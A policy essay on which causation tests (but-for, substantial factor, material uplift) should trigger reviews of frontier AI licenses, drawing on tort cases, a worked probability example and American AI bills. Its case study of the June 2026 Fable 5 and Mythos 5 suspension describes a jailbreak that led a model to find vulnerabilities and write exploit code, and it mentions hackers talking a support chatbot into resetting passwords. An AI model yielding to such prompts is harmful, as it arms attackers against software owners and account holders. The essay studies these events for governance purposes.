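# Attributing real-world harm to a frontier AI model in license reviews

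## What a license review must decide, and three tests of cause

A frontier AI license would be a government permission that a company must hold before it trains or releases one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Governments already license nuclear plants, airlines and drug wholesalers this way, checking the applicant beforehand and keeping some power over the business afterwards. In a license review, the regulator uses that power to reconsider a developer's license, and can then take no action, add conditions, or suspend or revoke the license. A review trigger is the kind of event that requires or allows the regulator to open a review. It does not mean the developer has been found at fault.

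Serious harm is the obvious trigger for a license review, but harm from an AI model usually reaches its victims through someone else, such as a criminal who asked the model for help or a stranger who altered a downloaded copy. The regulator then must decide how large a part the model needs to have played before the harm counts against its developer's license. Courts have worked on similar questions for more than a century, and their tests of cause lead to different results on the same facts. Two of the three tests that matter for licensing, but-for cause and substantial factor, come from American courts. The third, material uplift, is a term from AI policy, and its closest legal parallel is a line of British cases on industrial disease.

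### What the regulator could do after approval

The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, published a complete draft of a licensing law, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Congress has not passed it. The bill would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with power to issue permits, monitor AI hardware and act in emergencies.

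The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the bill section by section. The agency would sort models into tiers, at first largely by the amount of arithmetic in the final training run. Below 10^24 operations, a developer has no obligations. Above that threshold, it must register its training plan, test the model every month, and stop and report if the model scores 80% on any listed benchmark. A "high concern" model needs separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and deployment. A panel of three decides each application within 60 days and can attach conditions such as outside audits, caps on computing power or compulsory insurance. An applicant who loses can appeal to a board and then to the courts.

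A deployment permit covers one final version of a model and one set of users, so a substantial change to either requires a new permit. Knowingly breaking a permit's conditions is a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. If the President declares an emergency over AI and national security, the government can suspend permits, seize weights or halt all frontier work. These measures can last up to a year before Congress has to agree to them. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, told a critic in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without the President's approval.

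In thezvi's account, suspension appears only among those emergency powers. They exist to head off an imminent risk, so an official can use them without settling who caused what. The felony provision requires only a knowing breach, whether or not harm results. On this reading, the bill has strong tools for dealing with imminent disasters and disobedience, but no ordinary procedure for reopening a permit because of a past harm. A license review would be that procedure, and someone would have to write the rule for what triggers it.

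Later proposals are narrower but, judging by their summaries, have the same gap. The successor bill from the Center for AI Policy (2025) exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and ties deployment permits to an independent audit. The FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Trahan summarizes in *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), would have the government license outside verifiers and give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict a frontier developer's activity. The Trump administration's framework for frontier models is voluntary, and the Center for American Progress (2026) reports that officials finalized it in August without publishing it.

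The wording of the trigger also matters for constitutional reasons. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill "prior restraint", the legal term for censorship before publication. Whether he is right depends on how far American courts treat model software and its outputs as speech, which they have not settled. If they do, a licensing scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government would carry the burden of justifying a refusal. A trigger that reopens a license whenever a model is "involved" in something bad would be hard to defend under those requirements. thezvi supports most of the bill but also worried about official discretion, because the agency may weigh an applicant's reputation, and officials could use that to favor insiders or punish a company that has annoyed them. A written test of cause would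 limit that discretion somewhat.

### Opening a review, imposing a sanction, awarding damages

"Cause" means different things at different stages, and much of the confusion about AI and responsibility comes from applying one stage's standard at another.

The causal standard for opening a review can reasonably be low, because a mistaken review takes a company's time, requires lawyers and does some harm to its reputation, while wrongly declining to review may leave a dangerous gap in place. Some regulators apply almost no causal standard at this stage. American aviation rules define a reportable accident as an occurrence "associated with the operation of an aircraft", and investigators find out later whether the aircraft had anything to do with it. thezvi made a related argument about appeals under the 2024 bill. Criminal courts give the accused several chances because the worst error there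 is to punish the innocent. In licensing, thezvi argued, the priority should be never to release a model in error, yet companies get "multiple bites at the apple". The argument seems to me stronger for opening a review than for revoking a license, which could put a company out of business.

A sanction requires more, but not necessarily causation. A regulator can punish a developer for breaking a permit condition even if nobody was hurt, as the felony provision shows. It can also impose a new condition on a developer that did nothing wrong if an incident has exposed an unforeseen danger. Causation matters here mainly as evidence, because a closer link between the model and the harm gives the regulator more reason to think that changing the model or its safeguards would prevent similar harm.

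In a damages suit, by contrast, a particular victim seeks money from a particular defendant, and the court normally requires proof that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused that victim's loss. The 2024 bill gives developers a duty of care and also makes them strictly liable, which means the victim need not prove carelessness. Liability is joint and several, so any one of the responsible parties can owe the whole sum. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that it released the model openly or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment.

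A license review and a damages suit can reach opposite results. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, under government authority, certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from tort liability (the ordinary duty to compensate people one has wronged) for what their customers do with the models. Under such a scheme, a victim of misuse might have no claim against the developer, but the certifier would still want to know whether the developer's safeguards had failed. Conversely, a company may owe a great deal for one disastrous fault that it has since repaired, leaving a regulator nothing to fix.

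### From the developer to the victim

The simplest route from a model to a harm has four parties, with a side branch for copies:

```
developer --> deployer --> user --> victim
    |
    +--> open weights --> someone who modifies a copy --> user --> victim
```

The developer is the company that trains the model. A deployer puts the model to use or offers it to others in a product, and may be the same company as the developer, as when OpenAI runs ChatGPT. A user asks the model for something, and the victim may never have used the model.

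How much the developer can do after release depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Users reach a hosted model only through the provider's servers, so the provider can watch for abuse and cut people off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run them privately and change them, and nobody can recall the copies. Fine-tuning or otherwise modifying a model produces a derivative, which may lack the original's safeguards. The 2024 bill directed the agency to weigh the benefits of open development against the chance that a dangerous open system might be impossible to remove from the market. thezvi thought this compromise incoherent, since an open model would fail most of the bill's own criteria for deployment, including tracing its use, monitoring it and shutting it down. Suspending a hosted model's license can stop ongoing harm, but suspending an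 open model's license mostly affects what the developer may release next.

An intervening act is a choice by another person that comes between the first party's conduct and the harm. Courts handle such acts through proximate cause, the legal limit on how far responsibility follows a chain of causes. Without such a limit, a steelmaker could be liable for every stabbing with a knife made from its steel. Judges often set the limit at what the first party could have foreseen, and a stranger's deliberate crime is the classic example of an act that breaks the chain of causation.

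Under section 449 of the Second Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of American common law, a third party's crime does not excuse a careless party if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A hotel that hands out copies of its room keys, for example, is not excused when a burglar uses one. Fear of what malicious users will do is a large part of the case for licensing frontier models, so in license reviews this exception would cover nearly all misuse. A developer can fairly reply that misuse in general is foreseeable for any general-purpose tool, and that the regulator should ask whether this kind of misuse, on this scale, was foreseeable. These questions concern proximate cause, which limits responsibility for harms that a party did help to cause and is separate from the three tests below.

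Misuse accounts for a large share of the harms on record, although the figure depends heavily on which incidents are counted. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. It examined whether companies had warned investors of such harms in their filings with the SEC, the American securities regulator. Of the 9,001 incidents, 3,828 (43%) fall under "malicious actors and misuse", which includes fraud, cyberattacks, weapons, disinformation and surveillance. Among the 1,901 incidents matched to company filings, the share is 8%.

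The drop comes from the matching. The smaller set includes only incidents with a named company that files with the SEC, and the records for 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents list no provider or deployer. The set also leaves out private companies, which is a serious loss here because OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. I would therefore use the 43% and treat the 8% as a fact about listed companies.

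Even the 43% is only a rough guide to how often a human wrongdoer stands between model and victim, because of how the incidents were coded. Two language models applied a written codebook. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled every incident, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labeled a tenth of them. On 100 incidents that a person also coded, Opus and the person agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The labels therefore look reliable, but the misuse label describes a kind of harm, not how it came about. In April 2026, for example, hackers talked Meta's support chatbot into resetting passwords and took over Instagram accounts. This is misuse in the ordinary sense, but the codebook classes it as a security vulnerability. The databases also rely on press coverage, and they count events to which an AI system led "directly or indirectly",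 a looser link than courts would accept for damages.

Another coding rule matters for licenses. Each incident was linked to whoever provided or deployed the AI system, not to the maker of a component, such as a general-purpose model inside another company's product. Including upstream makers that were among the listed companies added only 53 incidents. Such cases may be rare, or news reports may seldom mention whose model the product used. In the second case, a regulator who starts from public records will often not know which license to reopen.

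### But-for cause

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. This is the default test of cause in most areas of American law, and the Supreme Court stated it clearly in *Burrage v. United States* (2014).

Marcus Burrage sold heroin to Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, who died after a binge on several drugs. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the use of the drug sold. Medical experts testified that heroin had contributed to the death, but they could not say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, the jury convicted, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Scalia, writing for the Court, held that "results from" ordinarily means but-for cause, and gave the example of a man who is poisoned when already weakened by several diseases.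 The poison is a but-for cause of his death if he would have lived without it, even if the diseases also contributed and the poison's part was small.

The government objected that drug users often mix drugs and that a but-for rule would let many sellers escape. The Court answered that Congress could have written "contributes to" and had not. It also asked the government how large a contribution its looser test would require, and the government could not give a figure. Anyone drafting a review trigger who wants a looser causal link will have to write it into the text, and will then face the question of how large a contribution is enough.

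The but-for test is known to fail when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose an attacker asks two AI models, from two developers, for a way into a hospital's network, and each supplies a method that would have worked. If either model had been unavailable, the attack would still have succeeded with the other. Neither is a but-for cause, so neither developer's license would come up for review, even though both models helped the attacker. The Court in *Burrage* knew of this problem but left it open because nobody had shown that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. It also declined to decide what foreseeability would require, since the but-for question settled the case.

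### Substantial factor

American courts have addressed the two-cause problem in cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire for which the railway was responsible merged with another of uncertain origin and burned the plaintiff's land. The railway argued that the other fire would have burned the land anyway. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected this defense and approved a jury instruction allowing liability if the railway's fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

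The Second Restatement generalized the idea. Under section 431, a careless act is a legal cause of harm if it is a substantial factor in bringing the harm about. In the comments, "substantial" means that the effect is large enough for reasonable people to regard the act as a cause in the everyday sense, which implies responsibility. Section 433 lists things to weigh, including how many other factors were at work and whether the act set a force in motion or merely created a situation that was harmless until someone else intervened. A developer whose model did nothing until a criminal typed a request would rely heavily on that last point.

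The phrase "substantial factor" misleads, however, because section 432 keeps the but-for test for most cases. Conduct is not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened without it, except where two forces were each sufficient to cause the harm. California, which uses the substantial-factor test widely, does the same. Its standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be "more than a remote or trivial factor" but need not be the only cause. An optional sentence in the instruction rules out conduct if the same harm would have occurred anyway, and judges omit that sentence when there are independent sufficient causes. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois*, a 1997 asbestos case, the state's supreme court added that an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" part in the injury is not enough.

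The American Law Institute abandoned the phrase "substantial factor" in the Third Restatement, whose volume on physical harm came out in 2010. The drafters said the phrase was confusing and that courts had misused it, sometimes to relax the but-for test and sometimes to tighten it. Section 26 adopts the plain but-for test. Section 27 adds a rule for two sufficient causes, under which both acts count if each would have been a but-for cause in the absence of the other. In the example of the attacker with two models, both developers therefore count as causes, and there is no need to decide whether either was a substantial factor. Section 36 excuses a party whose part in such a combination was trivial.

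A licensing law that uses the term "substantial factor" could be read in two ways. The strict reading is the but-for test with an exception for cases where either of two causes would have been enough on its own. On the loose reading, the model's contribution only has to be more than remote or trivial, even if other causes were also at work and the harm might have happened anyway. The loose reading is more useful for comparing tests, because the strict one rarely gives a different result from but-for. The loose reading suits a regulator who can see what the model did, from logs for example, but can't tell what the attacker would have done without it. Its weakness, which also hurt the government's argument in *Burrage*, is that two honest officials can read the same logs and disagree on whether the help was trivial.

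### Material uplift

In AI policy, "uplift" is the extra ability that a model gives to someone who wants to do harm. Uplift is material when the model meaningfully increases a person's chance of causing harm or the scale of harm they can cause. The baseline for comparison is what the person could have done without the model. Focusing on uplift shifts the regulator's attention from the single event to the risk behind it.

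British judges similarly allowed claims by workers who could not prove but-for causation. James McGhee got dermatitis after cleaning out brick kilns. His employer was not at fault for the dust itself but had provided no showers, so he cycled home each day caked in it. Doctors could say that the lack of washing materially added to his risk, but not that showers would have prevented the disease. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), the House of Lords, then the highest court for such appeals, held the employer liable. The Lords went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). The victims had mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and had breathed asbestos while working for more than one employer. Scientists could not identify whose asbestos had caused the disease, so every employer would have escaped liability on a but-for test. The Lords held that it was enough for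 each careless employer to have materially increased the risk.

An increase in risk seems to count as material if it is more than minimal. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld liability where exposure at a factory had raised a woman's risk of mesothelioma by 18% over the background risk from the general air.

The analogy has limits, because these cases are exceptions for an evidential gap and courts have kept them narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen, but several of his other conditions could also have blinded him. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was the cause just because it had added to the risk. An attacker who uses an AI model usually has search engines, manuals and perhaps accomplices as well, which looks more like the baby's case than the asbestos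 workers'. A victim who relied on *Fairchild* to sue a developer for damages would probably lose. I think this objection has much less force against a review. The British courts hesitated because they were making a defendant pay for a loss it may not have caused, whereas a regulator who opens a review has not yet taken anything from anyone and wants to know about the risk in any case.

### A worked example

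In a hypothetical example, one kind of cyberattack succeeds 2% of the time when attackers have no AI model and 3% of the time when they have one. Relative risk is the chance of harm with the model divided by the chance without it, here 3%/2%, or 1.5.

Now picture 1,000 attackers who all use the model. Thirty succeed. Without the model 20 would have succeeded. If those 20 are all among the 30, the model made the difference in 10 cases, and the probability that it caused any given success is

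(3 − 2) / 3 = 1/3.

In general, with relative risk RR, the probability of causation is (RR − 1)/RR. It exceeds one half, the threshold for "more likely than not", only when RR is above 2. American courts have used this threshold. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects and relied on statistics had to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

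| Relative risk | Probability that the model caused a given success | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 15% | no |
| 1.5 | 33% | no |
| 2 | 50% | no, exactly even |
| 3 | 67% | yes |
| 6 | 83% | yes |

The formula assumes that the model never prevents an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. A model could prevent one by giving confident bad advice to someone who would have managed alone, or the provider could notice the requests and alert the police. Suppose that 5 of the 20 who would have succeeded unaided fail because they trusted the model. Thirty still succeed with it, but only 15 of them would have succeeded anyway, so the model accounts for the other 15, or half. If all 20 had failed this way, the model would account for all 30. Without the assumption, one third is therefore the lowest possible value, and the two success rates alone are not enough to determine the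 true one. The calculation also assumes that attackers with and without the model are otherwise alike. If better attackers are more likely to use models, some of the difference between 2% and 3% is due to their skill.

The average also leaves out differences between attackers. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attackers are experts, of whom 18 succeed with or without the model, and the other 900 are novices, of whom 2 succeed without it and 12 with it. The totals are still 20 successes without the model and 30 with it. But the probability that the model made the difference is 10/12, or 83%, for a successful novice and zero for a successful expert. A reviewer who learns which kind of attacker was involved can therefore reach a firm answer to the but-for question, where the overall average gives only one third. The baseline matters just as much. If an attacker refused by one model would have used another,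 the success rate without this model may be nearer 3% than 2%, and the uplift nearly vanishes.

In the plain version, the relative risk is 1.5 and nothing is known about individual attackers. A regulator that applies the but-for test to each of 30 successful attacks, on the civil standard of proof, finds each time that the model probably did not cause the attack. No review opens, although on the same figures the regulator can be confident that about 10 of the 30 would not have happened without the model. Under material uplift, the regulator can open a review if it regards the rise from 2% to 3%, which is 50% more successful attacks, as meaningful. Substantial factor, on the loose reading, depends on what the model did in the particular attack, which cannot be read from the percentages. If the model wrote the code that broke in, its contribution was more than trivial, whatever the attacker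 might have managed alone.

The material uplift test needs a threshold, because almost any useful tool raises somebody's chance of doing harm. Neither the British cases nor the word "material" supplies one. Uplift is also hard to measure. The 2% can't be determined from a single incident, so researchers have to estimate it by experiment, as one laboratory trial has tried to do for novices in biology. Because uplift exists before anyone is hurt, a regulator could in principle act on it without any incident, and an incident would mainly be a reason to measure it.

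Material uplift can be a harder test to meet than but-for cause. If a model raises the chance that an attack succeeds from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the relative risk is 3, and the model was probably a but-for cause of any such attack that succeeds. But the chance of success has risen by only 2 in 100,000. Whether that is material depends on whether the regulator uses the ratio or the difference, and on how many people a successful attack would kill.

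## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without alleging that either model had hurt anyone. No licensing law was in force, so the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreign countries and their citizens. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

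### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using that ability.

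Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it cut off all customers from both models. Amazon's cloud business, which resells the models, confirmed to Reuters that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

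On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Reuters saw the withdrawal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a passage in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on the release of future ones, and report malicious activity.

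Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the technique that had worried officials. The company says the classifier catches it more than 99% of the time, but acknowledges that it also flags harmless coding work more often. When a Fable 5 request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead. In a license review, this outcome would be described as new conditions on the license.

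### The reason for the order

Anthropic said the same day that the directive gave no specific account of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence of one. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Jacobs points out in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by then. The warning therefore did not come from an obvious enemy of the company.

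Anthropic disputed how much the finding mattered. It described the technique as asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. It gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

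These results come from Anthropic, whose models were suspended, and outsiders have little to check them against. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. If so, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards in place when the government acted. But the unit has since stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, and Congress began asking why in August.

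Anthropic wrote that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". The company had an interest in saying so, but the official explanations are consistent with its claim. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for goods or technology reaching someone who should not have them. DW likewise described the government's concern as vulnerabilities that could allow misuse. Officials may have held evidence that they did not share, but the reason they gave was a risk, and they cited no victim or attack.

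### Whether this amounts to a license

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models up to 30 days before release. A clause in the order provides that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or permit requirement for new AI models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created such a requirement anyway.

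Conner bases his case on the sequence of events. Two weeks after the directive against Anthropic, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The unpublished framework that the June order had called for followed in August. Conner accepts that no single step creates a licensing regime, but he argues that together they let the President set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when a company may release its model. He adds that the treatment of Anthropic discourages other companies from refusing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that usually opposes rules of this kind, also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework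 close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

Most public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. People who spoke to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge. The Next Web reported that the threshold for coverage is classified, though the framework as a whole is not. Developers learn the threshold only "as appropriate".

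Officials briefed invited companies on August 4 about the White House framework for testing AI models, and those companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). Companies that were not at the briefing do not know whether the framework would cover them. By September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking for its publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules. The White House had not released the text as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

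The administration's answer is mostly formal, because it rests on the order disclaiming licensing and on companies being free to decline to take part. A White House official told The Next Web that the framework was complete by its deadline and that talks with industry were under way. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the text private. Its more recent steps also rely on companies to supervise themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other signatories of a White House accord on AI agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

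Some of the evidence supports the administration. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not opt in, and a real license is not optional. But Lutnick undercut the formal answer when he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). His notice that a license was "no longer required" for exporting the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because an export license is permission to share technology with foreigners, not to sell it at home. In practice, the distinction made no difference to Anthropic, which could not separate foreigners from its other customers.

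Conner's description therefore fits the largest American developers of hosted models well. They have seen what the government can do to a company overnight, and the voluntary process is the obvious way to avoid the same treatment. The description fits open-weight models badly because the framework leaves them out. That is an odd gap in a scheme meant to prevent harm, since downloaded copies cannot be recalled and a review could keep such a model from the public only in the weeks before release.

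### Acting on risk instead of harm

A regulator that does not have to attribute a harm can act sooner. The June directive came three days after the release, whereas an inquiry into cause could not have begun until someone had misused the model, the victim had noticed, and investigators had identified the model the attacker used. A government that acts on a failed safeguard also avoids the dispute over intervening acts, since it does not have to decide whether a hypothetical criminal or the developer would be to blame.

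The case for having such a power is stronger than the case for using it in June. If the Amazon researchers had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, anyone who learned it could have used Fable 5 as if it were Mythos 5. A regulator required to wait for an attributed harm would have had to leave the model online until the first serious attack, and perhaps until the investigation into it ended. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both criticized the June order, but Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and the Center allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

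When an order does not rest on harm, the main loss is a reason that others can check. In a review based on harm, officials have to name the harm and explain the model's part in it, and the developer can use logs or experts to show that they are wrong. Anthropic instead had to work out the charge from conversations and then rebut its own reconstruction. The order also fits the reported reason poorly. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, which does not by itself explain why the order covered Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards and a short list of approved users. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, yet the order applied only to foreign nationals. There may be good answers to both points, for instance that officials worried about foreign access to Mythos 5 all along, but officials did not have to give them.

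Because the government stated no reason for the directive, it is also hard to rule out retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. Trump had called it a "radical-left, woke company", though he praised its chief executive after the June talks. None of this shows that the directive was retaliation. The warning came from one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and the government lifted the controls within 18 days, after the company had fixed the specific problem. A written finding would have let a court or Congress decide whether the directive was retaliation or a response to the warning.

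Anthropic's broader objection was that a narrow jailbreak is not enough to justify recalling a commercial model, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses and the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The government never said that this was its standard. If it was, every frontier developer would always be in breach and the regulator would choose which one to pursue, which is what a causation test is supposed to protect developers from.

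A regulator could get most of that protection back without waiting for harm. The law could state in advance which safeguard failures justify a suspension, require written reasons and let the developer go to court. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure and possibly a congressional override. Several bills in Congress would put a suspension power into statute, and American drug regulators already suspend companies for failed controls. A regulator could still act quickly if the law allowed the reasons and the hearing to follow shortly after the suspension.

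The harder part is writing the standard. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first. The companies writing the scale would also be judged by it, and the published proposal doesn't specify a score at which a government should step in. Even so, officials and a developer could settle a disagreement about a score by testing, which was not possible with the letter of June 12.

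### The three tests applied

All three tests assess how a model contributed to a harm, and nobody has identified a harm in this case. Under the but-for test, no review would open because there is no event that could have depended on the model. The substantial-factor test gives the same result. The Amazon researchers' logs might show in detail what Fable 5 wrote for them, but the researchers attacked no one, so the model's help did not contribute to any injury.

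Like the other two tests, material uplift cannot determine whether a particular harm should count against a license when there is no harm to assess. But researchers can measure uplift without an incident, and Anthropic made the necessary comparison by running the same tasks on weaker models. If an attacker could have got the same result from Claude Haiku 4.5, the relative risk from the jailbreak is about 1, and there is no uplift. That conclusion covers only the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, which Anthropic described as minor and relatively simple. It does not show whether the same jailbreak would have worked on harder targets, where Fable 5's underlying model is far better than Haiku and the uplift could have been large. A regulator with the power to act on risk alone would have wanted a test on those targets. If reviews could open only after harm had occurred, there would have been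 no review and nobody would have had to run that test.

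## How American frontier AI bills word the link between model and harm

American lawmakers have been revising their wording of the link between a model and a harm since early 2024, largely by borrowing from one another. California wrote the first version, New York and Congress then copied its successor, and the House bill still pending in December 2026 repeats several of California's clauses almost word for word. None of the main texts gives developers a license that a regulator could reopen after a harm. Their causal words mostly define the risks developers must manage and the incidents they must report. But anyone drafting a review trigger would probably start from these words, and small differences between them change which harms count.

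### From "materially enabled" to "materially contribute"

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have applied to "covered" models, roughly those that used more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million.

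The word "caused" alone would probably have meant but-for cause, as similar words did in *Burrage*. "Materially enabled" was meant to reach developers whose models helped somebody else commit the crime. Enabling people means letting them do something they could not do before, or could not do easily, so the phrase implies a comparison with a baseline. The first version of the bill, from February 2024, made the comparison explicit by referring to harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model.

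The final version moved the comparison into its exclusions. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. It also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, unless the model had materially contributed to the software's ability to do the damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. His reasons had little to do with causation.

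A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 and words the causal link as "materially contribute". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The exclusions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, cover publicly accessible information, lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

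The government needed wording like this in *Burrage*, but its lawyers there could not say how large a contribution is enough. California's statute answers that question only with the word "materially". British judges set a low threshold for a similar phrase in *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A steelworker had breathed silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault only for the smaller one. The House of Lords held the employer liable because any contribution that was more than negligible counted as material. American judges need not follow that case, and they may not have to rule on California's phrase for a long time, since the law mostly concerns planning and reporting.

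The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 kept "caused or materially enabled" and added a rule for harm that another person inflicts. Such harm counted against the developer only if its activities were a substantial factor in bringing the harm about, the other person's act was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or better safety procedures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended text, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's definition and uses "materially contribute".

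California's definition addresses a person who acts between the model and the harm only through the word "foreseeable". The sentence that New York dropped was more useful for licensing, especially its last condition, that the developer could have prevented the harm by reasonable measures. If no such measures existed, a regulator who reopens the developer's license has little to order.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk

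The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced on July 23, 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft they had released in June. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, they reworked the draft over seven weeks of comments. LawAI, a legal research institute, had already compared the draft's reporting duties to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

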